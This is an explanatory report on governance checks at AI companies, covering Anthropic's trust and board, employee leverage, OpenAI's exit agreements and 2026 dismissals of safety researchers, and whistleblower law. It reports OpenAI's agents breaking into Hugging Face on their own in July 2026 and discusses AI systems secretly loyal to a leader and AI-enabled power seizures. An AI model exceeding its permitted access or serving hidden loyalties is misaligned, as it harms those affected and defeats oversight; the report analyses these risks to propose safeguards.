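Anthropic would still have its duties as a public benefit corporation if the trust ended. According to KSL, the filing requires directors to keep following the rules on the company's public purpose even if Class T passes to somebody with no commitment to that purpose. These duties are as hard to enforce at Anthropic as at any other public benefit corporation.

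### Whether the trustees and directors are independent

Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 it had four trustees and one empty seat.

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute.
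- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

None of the four depends on Amodei for a career, so they pass the test that Dahlström and Lapuente's argument suggests. They are weaker on AI safety. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Mowshowitz thinks the trust has come to look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Stubbs can presumably follow a technical argument, and the trustees can ask Anthropic for the resources to get advice. But people new to a subject may not know which test results to ask for.

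The trustees could answer that their task is to choose good directors, which takes judgement of people more than technical knowledge. The directors they have chosen so far, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, have strengths similar to the trustees' own, having run or helped to run very large organisations. Like the trustees, none of them is known for work on AI safety.

The trust's influence is clearest on the board's safety and risk committee. The committee's only members are Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. The committee fills a gap that Stelling and colleagues had found, but its existence does not show that the directors have changed any decision about a model.

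Amodei has been chief executive since the company began, so every outside director joined during his tenure and also counts as co-opted by Coles and colleagues' measure. The label is misleading here, since Anthropic built the trust so that someone else would choose directors.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose may have one. Hastings held 9,410 shares at the time of the listing, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Liddell proposed to buy $3 million of shares. These sums may mean little to rich men, and any gain in the fund would go to charity, but the ban on a financial stake, the trust's most distinctive safeguard, does not cover the directors who would vote to delay a release.

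#### The vacant seat

Kreps's departure left six directors, three of whom the trust had chosen. The trust's choices had therefore held a majority for only about five weeks. The seat was still vacant in early October, when loops urged the trustees to fill it.

An empty seat on this board helps the chief executive. Under the charter in force before the listing, Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the other three did not, he could let the release go ahead. If the trustees had filled the fourth seat with someone who shared their directors' view, the delay would have won by four votes to three. The trust could therefore lose its majority by being slow to fill a seat, even if nobody removed a director or changed a rule.

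A vacancy among the trustees has a milder effect. Four trustees can tie in a vote on a candidate, which can't happen when all five vote. A deadline for filling empty seats would help with both problems. The trustees could also keep a list of candidates, since resignations are often sudden.

#### The nominating committee

Like SpaceX, Anthropic counts as a controlled company, so it does not need a fully independent nominating committee. It qualifies because the independent trust can elect most of its directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the committee, which she could not otherwise have joined because she is an executive.

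Her seat gives her no vote on the trust's directors, and the committee could not block the founders' choices for the three seats they fill. Her influence would be informal and depend on how much the trustees rely on the committee to find and assess candidates. Guo and Masulis's findings concern chief executives who sat on nominating committees themselves, but the findings are also relevant to a chief executive's sister and closest colleague.

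Anthropic used the exemption only in part. Most of its directors are independent by Nasdaq's test, and its audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express.

#### Unpublished agreements

Just before the listing, the trust agreement and a voting agreement were still private. The trust agreement governs how trustees choose their successors and how others can change the trust. The trust appeared to be a party to the voting agreement, and loops warned that this agreement might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. Both documents may be harmless, but outsiders who cannot read them cannot tell whether the trustees are independent or have promised to follow someone else's wishes. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing both.

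### The case for founder control and the case against it

Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reported. The argument is that they left OpenAI together, have stayed together since and understand the technology better than most investors do. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, which is easier for founders whom investors cannot outvote.

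The founders' votes also make a hostile takeover harder, which matters more for a company whose product could be dangerous in the wrong hands. It is also safer for seven people to share control than for one person to hold it.

This case would be stronger if Anthropic had no trust. Even without Class F, dissatisfied shareholders could not have taken over the board, because investors have no control over four of its seven seats. Nor could they have forced through a merger, since Delaware law requires the directors to approve one first. Class F therefore adds less protection from the market than the filing's language suggests. Its clearest benefit is that founders who cared about safety would still control the other seats and the general vote if the trustees became careless or too fond of profit.

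Critics object that this second line of defence guards only against outsiders. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* stresses that four people can control the general vote and that the public has to trust them to use that power well. Anthropic concedes part of this in its prospectus, which warns that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

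Outside shareholders sometimes raise dangers to the public. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, where activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Anthropic's shareholders can make similar proposals, but they cannot pass one if the founders oppose it. A proposal that wins most of the outside votes might still embarrass the founders into acting, which is a reason for Anthropic to publish the Class A result separately.

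The critics' argument is strongest on general shareholder matters and weaker on the board, where the trust can still outvote the founders' directors if it keeps its seats filled. How much this power matters depends on when the most important decisions are made. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep their special share until well after the time when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. While the founders hold that share, trustees who opposed them on a dangerous release would have to consider whether the staff would vote to keep the trust.

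## Employees as a check on company leaders

A chief executive cannot build a new model alone. Engineers have to prepare the data, keep thousands of chips running and test the result, and any of them may notice something wrong or refuse to continue. Most lack the job protection that American civil servants traditionally had, so their leverage comes mainly from the company's need for them.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, attributes AI researchers' leverage over company leaders to scarcity. An AI specialist had told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but standout researchers still earned $5 million a year or more, and a company that lost several of them could not quickly replace them.

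### What staff can do with their leverage

Researchers can bargain, for example by making outside safety tests a condition of staying. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies give way partly because they fear staff will see them as "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire talent. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In September Altman promised outside evaluators more access, as Anthropic had already done. The letter was only one of several pressures on him, so its effect is hard to isolate.

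Employees who refuse to work on a project take a risk, and they usually need many colleagues to join them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google chose not to renew it. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

Researchers with scarce skills can leave more easily, but their departure may give the leader a more agreeable staff. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, including two reportedly dismissed for leaking. Four of the eight appear not to have signed the 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return. Only about 30 employees had not signed, so these departures removed a noticeable part of the opposition. Researchers who leave can also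 found a rival company, as Anthropic's founders did, though that adds a competitor to the AI race.

Staff can take their concerns to managers or directors. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that slower testing would delay the models' release. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cite *The New York Times*.

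Similarly, OpenAI's directors knew about security complaints for years, but staff could not make them act. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that staff complained to the company's leaders and board even before ChatGPT launched, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. In August 2026, a month after the break-in, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

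### How shares and references tie staff to the leader

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or are earned in instalments over several years. Researchers who leave early, willingly or not, normally lose the shares they have not yet earned.

Even vested shares can tie an employee to the company. Staff at a private company can often sell their shares only in sales that the company organises, so its leaders influence who gets cash and when. OpenAI's staff are still in this position. A stock market listing makes staff less dependent on management, because they can sell vested shares without its help once any restrictions on early sales expire. Employees who criticise leaders also have to worry about references, because their next employer may contact their old manager.

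Suppose a researcher has $3 million of unvested shares and would give up $2 million of their own money to stop a dangerous release. Speaking out alone has a 10% chance of stopping the release and a 40% chance of getting the researcher fired, which would forfeit the shares. The expected benefit is 0.1 × $2 million, or $200,000, and the expected loss is 0.4 × $3 million, or $1.2 million. The researcher therefore stays quiet, despite caring a lot about stopping the release.

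| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Does the researcher speak out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with no other offer | $200,000 | $1.2 million | No |
| Alone, but a rival would replace $2.75 million of the shares | $200,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| With fifty colleagues, so that success has a 50% chance and dismissal 10% | $1 million | $300,000 | Yes |

A rival's offer affects the researcher's decision by reducing the loss, while colleagues affect it by raising the chance of success and lowering the chance of dismissal. If a bad reference cut the rival's offer to $1 million, the expected loss would rise to $800,000 and the researcher would again stay silent. Winning would also cost the researcher $250,000 if they owned $5 million of vested shares and the cancelled release lowered the shares' value by 5%.

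A company could loosen these ties without paying people less. For example, if it dismisses an employee who has made a safety complaint, it could let their shares keep vesting until an independent arbitrator has ruled on the dismissal.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI put even vested equity at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. To be sure of keeping his equity, he had to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage OpenAI. He refused, although the equity was worth nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

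Judging by results alone, few people would give up $2 million for a one-in-ten chance of changing a company's course, because they would have to value success at more than $20 million. Kokotajlo may also have valued the freedom to speak for its own sake.

The journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in *Vox* in May 2024. The agreement forbade people who signed it from mentioning that it existed, so they could not explain their silence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to cancel vested equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity, some of which Altman had signed. Within a week of her first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise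 not to criticise it.

Publicity ended the practice, and that publicity began with someone who was prepared to lose the money. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

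### Three dismissals in autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking secrets about its models' design, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to write to an outside safety researcher, whom Constantin identifies as Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week after the phone checks.

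OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces in full, the company also says that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

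The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, and he believes he was fired for those warnings.

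Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he denies leaking anything, and the three researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and says she could not get the IT department to remove it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, she told the executive when she opened a sensitive email by accident. The letter also says the three talked with board members and senior executives about their outside contacts.

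OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people who work on security use them routinely. Whoever is right, if other employees see three outspoken colleagues lose their jobs and never learn which rule the three broke, they will assume that speaking to outsiders is dangerous. Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case in January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

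If OpenAI asked an independent director to review the evidence before dismissing safety staff, it could protect its secrets while discouraging candour less. Employees would know that someone other than the accused researchers' managers had checked the case.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to answer eleven sets of questions by November 13. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's September promise to give them the same access as employees.

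One of those terms limits what employees can reveal through an evaluator. Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that refusal.

### What California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. It also extends the state's whistleblower law, which already protected employees who reported illegal conduct to the authorities or to a manager.

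Any employee may now report a company for breaking SB 53, such as by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or ignoring its own framework. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this group could include most people who work on safety and security or only a few specialists, and that a court may have to decide.

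These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The quarterly summary is the most useful part for a board because it gives directors a source of bad news other than the chief executive.

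An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. Under SB 53, once the employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The law still leaves large gaps, most of which the Institute for Law & AI identifies.

- A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who expects 40 deaths, or hundreds in separate accidents, does not qualify.
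- The risk must also come from help with weapons of mass destruction, an AI system's own crimes or cyberattacks, or its escape from human control. If a founder ordered a model to attack a rival's computers, the attack would fall outside the definition because a person had directed it. An employee could still report it as an ordinary crime.
- Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangers. Nor do outside evaluators.
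- The law does not expressly protect anyone who warns the public, even about an imminent danger.
- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer, that is 0.002% of a year's revenue.

These gaps partly apply to the dismissals at OpenAI. If Korbak or Balesni had warned managers about a specific catastrophic risk, SB 53 might protect that warning. It would probably not protect what they told METR or Redwood Research, because neither is a public authority or an OpenAI manager.

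Congress may also replace California's law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a proposal for federal rules that would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models. The proposal had not reached the House floor by September.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support in May 2025. The Senate sent it to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

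| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, but only some of them for risks that break no law | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of the law, and catastrophic risks above a high threshold | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public |
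| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager |
| Remedy for retaliation | Damages and court orders | The old job and double back pay |
| Cash reward | None | None |

Legisletter's *S. 1792* describes the bill's remedies and who could receive reports. The bill's broader definition of a danger would help someone who expects serious harm below California's threshold. Senator Chuck Grassley also wants to stop exit agreements from silencing people. His staff say in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and confidentiality terms deter people from going to the government.

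Double back pay would be a weak remedy for many AI researchers if it did not include lost shares. Someone with a $400,000 salary who spent a year out of work would receive $800,000, much less than the $3 million of unvested shares in the earlier example. A reinstatement order could restore the shares, but only if it came soon enough and the company did not then make the job unbearable.

### Evidence on fraud and rewards

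No study has yet tested whistleblower law at AI companies, so the best evidence comes from research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

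Rewards appeared to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the American government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are most relevant in health care, because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in that industry but only 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

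In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act led to more whistleblower lawsuits. The government also investigated the lawsuits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and more of them ended in a settlement. If money had mainly attracted weak complaints, the government should have joined a smaller share.

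Rewards seem to work because they can make speaking up worth the risk. The prospect of $10 million can outweigh the loss of a career, while a promise to restore the old job can at best bring that loss close to zero. The evidence on rewards therefore offers little direct support for SB 53 or the federal bill, since neither includes a reward.

### Dangers that break no law

Existing whistleblower rewards suit fraud because fraud leaves money to recover. Suppose a researcher thinks a planned release has a 2% chance of killing thousands of people, but the company has told no lies and has followed its own framework. The government would have no fine or stolen money to share with the researcher, however valuable the warning was.

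The warning is also hard to verify. An accountant who exposes false invoices can point to the invoices, and a trial may later prove the accountant right. But even if the researcher's estimate is correct, there is a 98% chance that nothing will happen, and the company can then call the fear baseless. An employee thinking about future jobs has reason to worry about that outcome.

A report may have no effect even if the employee who makes it is protected. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company breaks the law, and that no federal authority has established responsibility for these risks. In the overseer's calculation, protection reduces *c*, but *s* stays low if the official who receives the warning cannot stop the release.

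SB 53 makes companies follow their own safety frameworks, so some dangers become legal violations, though a company can respond by promising less. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety tests may also break securities law. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An employee who exposed a lie about a dangerous model could receive this award, but an employee who reported a danger the company had honestly disclosed would not.

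A government could pay employees fixed awards for warning about serious risks. An expert panel would have to judge whether the employee had good grounds at the time, without waiting for a disaster, since the warnings are meant to help prevent one. The panel would also need the power to delay a release while it examined the evidence.

### When leaders need fewer people

Employee checks on company leaders depend on those leaders needing people to do the work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end that need. Anyone who has tried to seize power over a country has needed cooperation from many others, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. AI systems that did the same work and obeyed only the leader would remove this restraint.

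The paper also warns that a leader of an AI project could build systems that appear to serve their users but are secretly loyal to the leader, and that a few senior people could keep exclusive access to very capable AI and use it for strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks. The argument is mostly about governments, but it applies to an AI company sooner, because the company gets the systems first. A founder who wanted to use a model privately against a business rival might need help from half a dozen engineers today, but might later be able to do it without them.

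Company leaders have a reason to automate AI researchers' work. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that these researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour at AI companies, so doing so could give the leading company a growing advantage.

A simple model shows how refusal loses its force. Suppose all staff are equally productive and a fraction *r* of them refuses to work on a project. If AI can take over a fraction *a* of the work, the refusal stops the project only if

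*r > a*

A fifth of the staff could stop a dangerous release if AI could replace 10% of employees, but not if it could replace 50%. A group as large as the 96% who signed the letter at OpenAI still could. A minority with a safety concern therefore loses the power to stop a release long before AI can replace everyone. Real work is less uniform than this calculation assumes, so a few people with skills that AI lacks might stop a project on their own.

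Companies' statements about their own code suggest that *a* is rising, but not that researchers have become dispensable. Stix and colleagues report that Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. They also quote Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year.

Neither statement gives a value for *a*. Amodei's was a forecast, and writing code is only part of research. Somebody still has to choose the experiments, check the results and deal with the failures. Some of this work, such as watching a training run, also lets people notice problems. If AI agents take over that work and report only to managers, staff may lose information about a project before they lose the power to halt it.

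AI could also restrain leaders if its developers train it to refuse illegal orders and report serious misconduct. But the people who control its training could weaken those refusals, and they have no comparable control over an engineer's conscience. AI systems may also act in ways that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so replacing staff with AI does not guarantee a leader's control.

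Davidson and colleagues propose giving several groups access to the most capable systems, so that no leader has abilities that overseers cannot match. Within a company, these groups could include the board, the safety team and outside evaluators. The company would also log how people use its models and forbid systems with secret loyalties. Independent experts would inspect the models and their training for signs of such loyalties. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend written rules on who may use internal models and for what, with a dedicated board to oversee their use.

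Logs would raise *q*, the leader's chance of detection, only if the leader could not switch them off or dismiss the people who read them. Shared access is harder to arrange safely. NDTV reports that anyone at OpenAI who could see its code could also see technical details of many other projects, which worried staff who feared foreign spies. When Anthropic agreed to give METR access similar to an employee's, it withheld the designs of its models because they might leak. A company can reduce that risk by letting overseers use a model and read its logs without giving them a copy of it.
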